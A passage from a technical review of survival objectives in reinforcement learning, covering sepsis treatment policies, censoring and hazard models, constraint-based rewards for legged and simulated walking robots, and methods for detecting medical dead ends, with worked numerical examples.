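Almost the whole difference comes from hours in which clinicians gave fluids alone. The survival agent's vasopressor use was similar to the clinicians' overall, and among patients who died, both fell as death approached. The agent with the usual rewards recommended more vasopressors near death. Nanayakkara had earlier suggested that clinicians' use falls because they stop these drugs when a family decides to end extraordinary measures. The survival agent had no information about such decisions, so its similar pattern remains unexplained.

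The high share of untreated hours might mean that clinicians give too much fluid. It might also come from the way doctors choose whom to treat, a problem called confounding by indication. Suppose there are equally many mild and severe cases, but the records don't show which are which. Mild cases have an hourly hazard of 0.1% whatever the doctor does. Severe ones have a hazard of 4% without treatment and 2% with it. If doctors treat 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, the hazard is 1.8% among treated patients and 0.5% among untreated ones. A hazard model trained on these records would estimate that treatment almost quadruples the risk, even though it halves the risk in severe cases and has no effect in mild ones.

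Nanayakkara does not claim that the learned policy is better than the clinicians' or earlier ones. Its recommendations varied between passes through the data, so he averaged three versions of the network to make them more stable.

### Judging a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of patients' treatments and outcomes to estimate what would have happened under another policy. The most direct form uses patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was more typical of that policy than of the clinicians.

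Such matches soon become rare. Given the shares of the nine treatments in Nanayakkara's experiment, the agent and the clinicians could have agreed in at most 59% of hours. If they agreed that often and each hour were independent, a full day of treatment would match for about one in 280,000 patients, but the data contain only 18,472 patients. An evaluation of the survival policy would rest on very few patients or on a model's estimates for treatments that nobody gave. Nanayakkara adds that the usual evaluation methods assume a fixed reward, which makes it even harder to compare policies trained for different goals.

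Preparing the data can cause further errors. Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, and researchers usually sort these events into equal time intervals, called bins. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined how this affects data on insulin treatment in the MIMIC-IV database. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 10:40 and a nurse increases the insulin dose at 10:50. To keep later measurements from leaking into a decision, researchers often pair each action with measurements from the previous bin. The higher dose then appears to respond to a normal blood sugar reading from 9:30, and the rise in blood sugar appears to follow the higher dose. Binning reversed the order for more than 70% of the pairs of measurements and dose changes that shared a bin.

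Frost and colleagues then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some animal studies. They trained three algorithms on simulated records with the original timing and on versions resampled into 10-minute, 2-hour and 4-hour bins. With 4-hour bins, all the agents performed worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timing. Off-policy evaluation on the binned data nevertheless predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's. On data with the original timing, the predictions were fairly accurate.

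The simulator chose the gaps between decisions at random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals. Nanayakkara used 1-hour bins, narrower than those in many sepsis studies, but the reversals in the insulin records were already common at that width.

Policies learned from health records are rarely tested on people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from health records, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested a policy in a prospective trial on people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied only on existing records. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, warn that without a standard procedure, earlier work often used strategies that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

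### Survival goals in recent critical-care studies

Most recent studies aimed at survival use a penalty for death instead of a survival probability. The best known, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Its agent recommended when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add to norepinephrine. According to a summary by Lesnick, the agent recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%, and the agent's median start time was 4 hours instead of 5. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81).

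*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) questions both the reward and the result. The agent lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Leaving discounting aside, 20 reductions would make up for a death, so the objective did not strictly put survival first. An unrecorded factor linked to both vasopressin and death by as little as 46% could also explain the whole association. In randomised trials, drugs of this type lowered the risk of death by about 5%, a result also compatible with no benefit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah similarly argues that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

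*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares agents with and without a survival term more clearly. Romero-Hernández and Camara used records of 47,144 stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives. One policy was trained only to reduce pain. The other was also penalized if the patient died before discharge or within 30 days after it, and this penalty was ten times as large as the one for maximum pain throughout the stay.

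In the stays held back for testing, mortality was higher where clinicians' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12) and lower where they were closer to the policy with the survival term (−0.32). For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy used more opioids, while the policy with the survival term used fewer and relied more on the sedative propofol. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and stress that they are associations. The correlations may instead arise because a policy with low opioid doses agrees best with the records of patients who needed few opioids, and those patients may have been less ill to begin with.

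Researchers disagree about which deaths an agent should be penalised for. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, argue that an agent should be judged only on outcomes it can control. An agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But if an agent is penalised only for deaths in the unit, its reward doesn't depend on whether patients leave well enough to stay alive. Nanayakkara also notes that survivors of sepsis often return to hospital and have a shorter life expectancy.

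Xu and colleagues also object to rewarding survival alone. A single reward at the end of a stay gives an agent little information about which hourly decisions mattered, and the agent might keep patients alive through needlessly aggressive treatment. They had a language model write reward functions that favour normal vital signs, give less weight to old measurements and subtract a penalty for each treatment. On three tasks, the resulting policies scored 60% to 77% above the clinicians and also beat those trained with standard rewards. These scores come from off-policy evaluation, so they depend on the same scarce matches.

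Some studies cite a correlation between the agent's value estimates and survival as support for its policy. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used 3,070 patients for training and testing and 372 from another database, and reports that patients with higher expected returns survived more often. A model that only recognised which patients were seriously ill would produce the same correlation.

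### Learning a hazard from unfinished records

A hazard model has to be trained on episodes in which the event never happened as well as those in which it did, because leaving out the former makes the event look too frequent. Suppose an agent fails at step 3 in one run and at step 5 in another, and a third run stops at a time limit after 12 safe steps. The three runs contain two failures in 20 steps, so the best estimate of a constant hazard is 10% per step. Leaving out the third run gives two failures in 8 steps, or 25%. Treating the time limit as a failure gives three failures in 20 steps, or 15%.

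The general method gives each run a likelihood, which is the probability that the hazard model assigns to what happened:

event at step τ: h(τ) × Π (1 − h(k)) over all earlier steps k

no event up to step c: Π (1 − h(k)) over all steps k up to c

Training adjusts the hazards to make the observed runs as likely as possible. The second formula is for censored runs, which stopped before any event.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, use this mathematics for robots that have to reach a goal. The event is now arrival, so "survival" means that the robot is still on its way, and a good policy makes it short. The robot loses 1 for each step before arrival, and its value function is:

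V = −Σ γᵗ S(t)

Here S(t) is the probability that the robot has not arrived by step t. If the event is a failure instead of arrival and we remove the minus sign, the same sum is the expected discounted number of steps the agent survives, which equals the value of a survival bonus of 1 per step.

Learning values directly from observed arrival times avoids a weakness of Q-learning, which trains each estimate on the estimate for the next state, so errors can build up over a long task. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid robot, where reaching the goal can take 3,000 steps, the new method succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 12% for a method that chose actions in the same way but learned its values from the next state. The new method did worse on a task that required combining pieces of different recorded routes through a large maze, where it reached 31% and the older method 67%.

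The likelihood is valid only if the reason a run stopped is unrelated to when the event would have happened, as with a fixed time limit. A fall violates this condition. If a robot falls on its way to the goal and the run is marked as censored in the training data, the model treats the robot as one that might still have arrived. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues therefore exclude catastrophic failures from their theory and suggest a competing-risks model, with separate hazards for arrival and failure. The same problem arises in intensive care, where doctors release patients because they have recovered, so treating release as ordinary censoring would distort the hazard of death. Nanayakkara avoids this by treating release and death as two known outcomes.

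Longer medical studies cannot avoid censoring, because patients drop out or are still alive when the study ends. One remedy gives extra weight to patients who stayed under observation and are similar to those who left. If half of a group dropped out at random, each remaining patient counts twice. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) builds such corrections into decision trees for choosing treatments. *Counterfactual Q Learning via the Linear Buckley James Method* (2025) instead fills in the missing survival times. If a patient left after 12 months, and similar patients who lived that long survived 20 months on average, the method records 20 months.

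A model of the time to an event also leaves out what happens after the event. In a follow-up, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot trained to reach a goal as soon as possible lunged at it and fell over. The researchers redefined arrival as staying at the goal for several consecutive time steps, which gave the robot an incentive to slow down and keep its balance.

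### Events that recur

*Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for medical events that recur, where a patient can survive one week and fail the next. The example is low mood among first-year doctors in the United States, who may receive a supportive text message each week. The aim is to maximise the probability that, in every week of the study, good mood lasts longer than a chosen share of the week.

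If each week's outcome depends only on the doctor's current condition and on whether a message was sent, this probability is an expected product of weekly survival probabilities. Feng and colleagues instead maximise the expected sum of their logarithms, which is Yoshida's lower bound. They prove that the same policies maximise the sum and the product when the current state and action determine the next state. When the next state is partly random, the two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders, as in the gamble above.

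They also discount later weeks to make learning easier, and describe the discounted sum as a lower bound too. This is a mistake, because the logarithms are never positive, so discounting can raise the sum but never lower it. With two weeks at a survival probability of 0.5 each, the undiscounted sum is −1.39, the logarithm of the 0.25 probability of surviving both weeks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum is −1.32, which is above the true value. The discounted sum may still be a useful training goal, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum survival probability.

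Feng and colleagues estimate the weekly probabilities with two standard hazard models. In the Cox model, each feature of a person multiplies the hazard by some factor, and in the additive model each feature adds a fixed amount. In simulations, policies trained on these estimates produced up to 14% more time in the good state than an existing method designed to maximise that time. Because the existing method was already optimising for the measured outcome, the gain probably comes more from easier learning than from the change of objective.

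The test on real data used records from 1,176 doctors over 26 weeks. Weeks with a missing mood score counted as censored, which affected 87.8% of the data. The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to mood, which is doubtful if people skip the daily question when they feel low. The estimated probability of good mood improved most, by up to 35%, when the threshold was the highest possible mood score for the whole week. However, Feng and colleagues advise against thresholds near the maximum, because estimates there depend on rare outcomes.

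## Discounting future reward by the chance of survival

In Nanayakkara's survival Q-function, the chance of surviving the next hour replaces the discount factor, and the only goal is for the patient to leave intensive care alive. A robot usually has to perform a task as well as survive. Several methods keep the task reward but count less of the future reward after the agent breaks a limit, even if the violation causes no physical failure.

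### Ending the episode at a violation

The simplest version takes away all future reward by ending the episode. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) converts a CMDP into an ordinary MDP that any standard algorithm can solve. A counter adds up the agent's costs, and when the total exceeds the budget, the episode ends with a final reward, rₑ.

They prove that in deterministic tasks of fixed length, the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy for the CMDP if rₑ is low enough. Suppose the best safe policy earns 20 and an unsafe one earns 30 before its first violation. Ending the episode at that violation doesn't make the safe policy better unless rₑ is also below −10. In such cases rₑ is a failure penalty, and the designer still has to find a low enough value for it.

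Ending episodes early saves time because the agent doesn't explore forbidden states. But it also keeps the agent close to its starting point, since most early attempts end quickly. To help the agent generalise to unfamiliar states, Sun and colleagues added a small network that summarises the agent's most recent steps. They tested the method in a maze with lava, where the agent always started in the centre. The method succeeded 10 times out of 10 on an easy layout and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded twice on each, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier succeeded three times on the easy layout and once on the hard one.

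Sun and colleagues also tried ending the episode at the first cost in tasks that allowed a certain amount of cost per episode. In a car navigation task with a budget of 50, this stricter rule led to lower cost and higher reward than letting the agent track its remaining budget. The rule fails in tasks that the agent cannot complete without some cost.

Early endings also helped three simulated walking robots, which learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. El Sallab and colleagues found the opposite in lane keeping, where every early ending slowed learning. This may be because a fallen robot has little useful left to learn, whereas a car that has left the track can still practise driving.

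### Constraints as Terminations

A robot with many limits breaks at least one of them at almost every step early in training. If each violation ends the episode, the robot never earns anything and has nothing to learn from. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, therefore take away only a share of the future reward. They call this share δ and calculate it from the size of the violation:

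δ = max over all limits i of pᵢ · min(1, cᵢ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a moving average of the largest recent violation of that limit. The weight pᵢ is the largest share of the reward that violating limit i can remove. The algorithm multiplies the reward of the current step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The robot keeps moving after a "termination", which exists only in this calculation.

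For example, suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton metres, the robot applies 3.5, and the largest recent excess is 2. With a weight of 0.25, δ is 0.25 × 0.5/2, or about 0.06, so the robot keeps 94% of its future reward. If the largest recent excess later falls to 0.5, the same violation gives a δ of 0.25 and the robot keeps only 75%. The robot therefore still has an incentive to improve as its violations shrink, but δ measures a violation relative to the robot's own recent behaviour rather than the physical danger.

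Chane-Sane and colleagues treat most limits as soft, raising their weight from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The limits on knee collisions, body collisions and the force on each foot are hard, with a weight of 1. Even so, a foot force that exceeds its limit by half the recent maximum removes only half of the future reward.

The formula uses the largest share instead of the sum. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to spacecraft, explains that this keeps simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming signal and lets a designer add limits without retuning the existing ones. But a robot already breaking one limit badly loses no more reward by breaking another slightly.

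Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, in simulation on flat ground with more than 60 constraint terms. The robot earned no reward when every violation ended the episode or when every limit was treated as hard. With a mix of soft and hard limits, it earned an average of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With the researchers' own version of an existing penalty-based method, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

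They then tested the policies on the real robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, cross a slope and climb a platform about as high as its body. The table averages the results over four training runs and ten attempts per obstacle.

| Training method | Success rate | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following the commanded speed | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Commanded speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
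| Walking-style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The style limits include keeping the body level, which is incompatible with climbing. In the first two versions, they applied only on flat ground.

Those two versions differed most on the sideways stairs, where the robot succeeded in 42.5% of attempts with the speed reward and 85% with the speed constraint. With the reward, it often would not walk over the stairs, which kept it within its limits but did not complete the task. With the constraint, ignoring the commanded speed also counted as a violation, and the robot took more risks.

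Researchers have since used the method on other robots. *SoloParkour* (2024) trains Solo-12 to cross obstacles using depth images, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies the method to Bolt, a two-legged robot. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a simulated four-legged robot with an arm spent as little as a tenth as much time over its soft limits as a robot trained without constraints, and it never exceeded a hard limit.

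In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) directly compared lost future reward with ordinary penalties. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, to cross rough ground while using little energy. The versions below differed only in how they treated the robot's operating limits. The violation rate is the share of time steps over the limit, for the joint and limit with the highest rate.

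| Treatment of limits | Violation rate | Terrain difficulty reached | Energy use (relative to weight and distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost future reward | 0.50% | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Penalties | 1.9% | 3.01 | 0.34 |
| None | 53.4% | 2.5 | 1.53 |

Losing future reward worked better than the penalties, but either one gave most of the improvement over having no limits. Kordos and colleagues tuned the penalty version less, trying only three values of a single weight shared by all the penalties. Only one value produced a stable gait, and they trained three runs with it, compared with twelve of each other version. A separate weight for each limit might have narrowed the gap.

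### Stochastic decision horizons

These methods work in practice, but it was not clear what constrained problem they solve. Milosevic and colleagues answer this question for a closely related method, stochastic decision horizons. It changes the agent's learning target in four steps:

1. The algorithm measures how far the agent exceeds each limit, scales the amounts to make them comparable and adds them up to give c.
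2. It converts the total into a continuation probability, α = exp(−λc), where λ sets how severely violations count.
3. It multiplies the reward of the step by α.
4. It multiplies the discount factor by α.

The Q-function then satisfies:

Q(s,a) = αr + γα E[Q(s′,a′)]

Without a violation, α is 1 and this is the ordinary equation for the value of a policy. If λ is 0.2, one unit of violation makes α 0.82, so the agent keeps 82% of the reward from that step onwards. After ten such steps, it keeps 0.82¹⁰, or 14%, of later reward, before ordinary discounting.

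Here "survival" means only that the agent passes an imagined random draw with probability α at every step. Unlike a hazard, which is the probability of a real event, α depends on λ and the scale of the violations. The designer chooses both, so an α of 0.82 does not mean the agent has an 18% chance of falling.

In Milosevic and colleagues' walking tests, a simulated body had to move at 1.085 to 1.315 metres per second with little muscle effort. Standing counts as one unit of violation. Suppose the body can stand without effort for a reward of 1 per step, or walk within all limits for 0.8. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth 100 and walking 80, so standing is the better choice. With λ at 0.2, standing is worth 0.82/(1 − 0.99 × 0.82), or about 4.3, while walking is still worth 80.

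Each violation removes a share of the agent's future reward, so one unit of violation reduces that reward by 14.5 if it is 80, but by only 1.45 if it is 8. An agent with little future reward therefore has little incentive to avoid violations.

### The survival constraint

To find the constrained problem behind this calculation, imagine that a clock stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Let B be 1 if the agent has passed every draw when the clock stops, and 0 otherwise. If r is the reward at that moment, Milosevic and colleagues show that the method fits the problem:

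maximise E[B·r] subject to P(B = 1) ≥ ρ

The designer sets ρ, the required survival probability. Small violations can greatly lower the agent's actual survival probability if they continue. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a constant violation of 0.05 units per step reduces it to about 50%, and standing still reduces it to about 4%.

However, the constraint applies to an average over stopping times, not to every moment. An agent that is perfectly safe for 300 steps and then certain to fail has a survival probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A 95% constraint would therefore allow this agent, which the designer might not expect.

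Adding the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, here η, gives two terms, which combine because P(B = 1) is the same as E[B]:

E[B·r] + η(P(B = 1) − ρ) = E[B·(r + η)] − ηρ

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for any fixed multiplier the agent solves the same problem as before with a constant η added to its reward. The constant works like a survival bonus, because the agent collects it only while B is 1. Suppose one policy has a survival probability of 0.5 and an expected reward E[B·r] of 0.40, and another has 0.8 and 0.35. The first policy is better when η is 0, but the second is better when η exceeds about 0.17.

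The algorithm uses only one multiplier, η, however many limits feed into α. But a fixed η doesn't guarantee any particular survival probability, so to reach a chosen probability ρ, the algorithm still has to estimate survival and adjust η during training.

The same calculation explains why a reward of 1 minus effort already pays for survival. If f is the effort, between 0 and 1, then:

E[B·(1 − f)] = P(B = 1) − E[B·f]

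The agent maximises its survival probability minus the effort it spends while surviving. This is the same as minimising effort with a multiplier of 1. Using −f alone as the reward would give the agent a reason to commit violations, as with the lunar robot's penalties, so the theory assumes that rewards are never negative.

### What happens after a violation

Milosevic and colleagues built two algorithms with this objective. Both also penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, a common way to keep learning stable or encourage exploration. The algorithms differ in whether this penalty continues after the agent fails one of the imagined draws.

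AS-SAC assumes that the agent enters an absorbing state, where it makes no more decisions, so later charges shrink along with later rewards. It builds on SAC, which encourages the agent to act somewhat randomly. VT-MPO assumes "virtual termination", in which the agent earns no more reward but keeps acting, so later charges keep their ordinary discount. It builds on MPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. In both, the simulator keeps running after a violation, and only a real ending, such as a fall, stops the episode.

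If the reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, part of the penalty is the same at every step. Ordinary SAC can drop this constant because it doesn't affect which policy is best. Under AS-SAC's assumption, an agent that survives longer incurs the constant more often, so dropping it changes the objective. In a one-state example from the paper, the best probability of choosing to continue is 0.71 with the constant and 0.98 without it. The effect was less consistent on benchmark tasks. Dropping the constant lowered a simulated four-legged robot's return from 2,779 to 1,895 but slightly raised a two-legged robot's return.

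### Tests on simulated walking

The main tests used three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. Milosevic and colleagues set limits on speed, the force of each foot on the ground, the torque at the ends of each joint's range, and the share of muscles in use. The reward was 1 minus effort, η was 0, and λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million training steps.

They compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which changes the penalty for effort during training depending on how well the body walks. Gait match measures, from 0 to 100%, how closely the joint movements and ground forces resemble those of healthy people. The table gives the best average over three random seeds reached during training, with the standard deviation between seeds.

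| Body | VT-MPO gait match | EWA gait match | Best point, VT-MPO | Best point, EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% ± 2.5 | 75.8% ± 7.1 | 4 million steps | 20 million steps |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% ± 1.7 | 69.3% ± 4.0 | 31 million steps | 41 million steps |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% ± 2.1 | 64.6% ± 4.7 | 21 million steps | 90 million steps |

The two methods walked about equally well, but VT-MPO varied less between seeds and had smoother training curves. Neither method trains on gait match, so the gait-match score can peak at any time, and Milosevic and colleagues warn against reading the step counts as learning times. The 21 million steps on the largest body therefore do not show that VT-MPO learned four times as fast. However, the researchers chose the limits for each body by searching for the values that gave the highest gait match, so the score is not entirely independent of the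 training.

AS-SAC reached a gait match of almost 90% on the smallest body in successful runs, but its results depended more on the random seed. In a simpler test with only a minimum speed, the agent never learned to walk in one of the three AS-SAC runs on the largest body.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested whether the effort term reduced the agent's survival. On the 22-muscle body, they trained one agent with the usual objective and another to maximise survival alone.

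| | Survival and low effort | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Measured survival probability | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Survival estimated by the agent's network | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length, out of 1,000 steps | 922 | 935 |

Removing the effort term lowered the task reward and did not improve survival. This fits the calculation above, in which the 1 in the reward already encourages survival. The result doesn't show that either policy reached the highest possible survival probability.

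The learned estimates were also about 0.09 too low. If the designer had required a survival probability of 0.65, both policies would have met the requirement, but the algorithm would have continued raising η because its estimate was below 0.60. These tests kept η fixed, so they do not show how well the method can reach a chosen survival probability.

### Why survival need not limit total cost

The survival-only agent violated its limits about a third more per step than the other, yet their survival probabilities were nearly the same. Survival probability and total violation can diverge much further than this. Let G be the agent's total violation when the imagined clock stops. The expected discounted cost in a CMDP is the average of G, while the survival probability is the average of exp(−λG).

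Suppose λ is 0.2 and one policy always has a total violation of 1, which gives it a survival probability of about 82%. Another policy has no violation 82% of the time and a violation of 1,000 the other 18%. Its survival probability is also about 82%, but its average violation is about 181 instead of 1. Once a violation is large enough to bring α close to zero, making it larger barely changes the objective, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer a serious violation to a catastrophic one.

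Milosevic and colleagues describe the difference with a violation-depth profile:

Ω(b) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1{Gₜ ≥ b}]

This is the expected discounted time the agent spends after its total violation has reached b. The expected cost is 1 − γ times the area under the profile. The survival probability depends on the same profile weighted by exp(−λb), so large values of b have very little effect on it.

Survival determines cost in one special case, when the profile is an exponential curve that starts at 1/(1 − γ) and falls at a rate set by the average cost τ. The survival probability is then 1/(1 + λτ), so with λ = 0.2, keeping the average cost below 5 is the same as keeping survival above 50%.

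Milosevic and colleagues checked how often this case applies by measuring the profiles of agents trained without limits on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tests. With gamma at 0.99, the curve should start at 100. The fitted curves started at 81 for HalfCheetah and 77 for Ant, two robots that must not run too fast. For CarButton, where a car must reach buttons among obstacles, the curve had the right shape but started at only 21. On PointGoal, where a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards, the agent had violations in only 13% of episodes, too few for a reliable fit.

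A curve that starts at 100 describes an agent that is almost certain to violate its limits from the beginning. This is plausible for a runner with no speed limit, but a policy that has learned to be safe should produce quite a different curve. The match is therefore weak evidence of how survival and cost relate once training has succeeded.

The table compares both algorithms with plain MPO, which ignores the limits. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode, which should be at most 25.

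| Task and training steps | Plain MPO | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 1 million | 8,654 / 979 | 2,021 / 1.6 | 2,608 / 0.2 |
| PointGoal, 1 million | 28.0 / 56.5 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| PointGoal, 3 million | – | 17.7 / 30.3 | 18.1 / 23.3 |
| CarButton, 1 million | 26.0 / 250 | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 |
| CarButton, 3 million | – | 0.8 / 58.8 | −1.6 / 4.0 |

On HalfCheetah, both algorithms reduced the cost to almost zero, far below the limit of 25. After 1 million steps, VT-MPO met the limit on six of the eight tasks and AS-SAC on five, but neither had a lower average cost than plain MPO on PointGoal or CarButton. After 3 million steps, AS-SAC met the limit on PointGoal with a useful reward, although its cost still varied widely between runs. It also met the limit on CarButton, but only with a policy that no longer attempted the task.

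Changing λ did not solve CarButton. With λ fixed at 0.005, AS-SAC earned a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232. With values from 0.05 to 0.5, it earned almost no reward, and its cost still exceeded the limit in three of four cases. The mismatch in the profile may not be the main reason for the failure, because none of the other methods compared met the limit on CarButton after 1 million steps either.

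Another difficulty is that α depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the budget is 1 and an action costs 1. The action is acceptable if the agent has spent nothing and unacceptable if it has already spent 1, but α is the same in both cases. An agent can respect such a budget exactly only if its state includes what it has already spent, which Sun and colleagues track with a counter.

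### When a violation still pays

All these methods discourage unsafe actions but do not forbid them. With λ at 0.2, an action with one unit of violation is the better choice if its reward and future value, before the reduction, are more than 22% higher than those of the best safe action. With λ at 0.9, the final value in the Safety Gymnasium tests, they must be about 2.5 times as high. Raising λ makes violations less attractive, but if α falls to zero at every violation, the method becomes early termination, with which Solo-12 learned nothing.

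Milosevic and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee for individual actions or states. For tasks that need one, they recommend supplementing or replacing the method with a mechanism that can block actions, such as a shield, which checks each action before the agent takes it.

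## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

A car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. It needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 26 metres from the wall, the driver can still avoid a crash. At 24 metres a crash is certain, although with full braking the car won't reach the wall for another two seconds. A state like this, where failure has not yet happened but every policy leads to it, is a dead end.

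A state can be close to failure in time without being a dead end. Suppose a second car is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. If neither car brakes, the slow one hits the wall after 0.4 seconds and the fast one after 1.2 seconds. But the slow car needs only 1.6 metres to stop, so its driver can still avoid the crash.

A label on the last few steps before a failure can therefore start after the failure has become unavoidable. With 20-millisecond steps, the fast car at 24 metres crashes 100 steps later even if it brakes fully, but the bell-curve label of Ye and colleagues starts to rise only much closer to the crash. No single longer window would suit every speed, because the car needs 5 seconds to stop from 40 m/s and 0.6 seconds from 5 m/s.

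### Dead ends and exploration

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which dead ends are common and the reward is far from the start, a combination they call the bridge effect. In a simple example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge, and stepping off starts a fall of random length. The agent keeps choosing actions during the fall, but these actions have no effect. If half the moves lead off the bridge and half lead forward, an agent moving at random crosses a 15-step bridge about once in 33,000 attempts and a 25-step bridge about once in 34 million.

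Their solution is to learn a second Q-function alongside the one for the task. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, but the reward is −1 for reaching a failure state and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. If Q_D is the best achievable value in this second problem, −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest possible probability of eventual failure after taking action a in state s. An action that is certain to lead to a dead end has a value of −1, no matter how many steps pass before the failure.

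The agent then limits how often it chooses each action:

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The designer has to identify the failure states, but the agent learns to find the dead ends itself. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the method, describes how. All estimates of Q_D start at 0, so the agent treats every action as safe until it learns otherwise. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards −1 if it has failed, and otherwise towards the highest Q_D in the next state. Because it uses the highest value, the agent recognises a dead end only after it has learned that every action there leads to failure.

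In the simplest version, the agent explores by choosing each action with probability proportional to 1 + Q_D. With estimates of −0.8, −0.1 and 0 for three actions, it chooses them 9.5%, 42.9% and 47.6% of the time. This agent learned to cross a 25-step bridge in fewer than 3,000 episodes, while three standard exploration methods could need millions on bridges of 11 to 15 steps.

The limit speeds up exploration, but it is a weak safety rule. It allows an agent to choose an action with a 50% risk half of the time, which gives the agent a 25% chance of entering a dead end at that step, even if its other action has no risk. Sometimes no policy can satisfy the limits. If there are only two actions and each has a 60% risk, the agent may choose each at most 40% of the time, which leaves 20% of its choices unassigned. Under the proportional rule, the agent would choose each action half of the time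 and exceed both limits.

### Medical dead ends

A medical dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used old records to look for treatments to avoid, because researchers can't let an agent explore in intensive care. They argue that limited records may not reveal the best treatment but can still show which treatments often precede death.

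The method uses two networks, both trained without discounting. The first estimates Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, and the second estimates Q_R, with a reward of 1 for recovery. Q_R is the highest achievable probability of recovery, the same quantity that Nanayakkara's survival Q-function is meant to estimate. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so the second network would be redundant if the values were exact. Because they are estimated, the second network serves as a check, and the method raises a flag only when both networks indicate danger.

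The data covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluids with five levels of vasopressors. For each four-hour period, the method took the median Q_D and median Q_R across the 25 treatments. It raised a red flag if the median Q_D was below −0.25 and the median Q_R was below 0.75. A yellow flag used the looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85.

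These limits are far from the value of −1 that defines a dead end. A red flag means the network estimates a risk of death of 25% or more for at least half of the treatments, even with the best care afterwards. Some of the other treatments may be much safer. Fatemi and colleagues warn clinicians not to read a red flag as proof of a dead end.

They tested the networks on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived.

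| Finding | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as in a dead end up to 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
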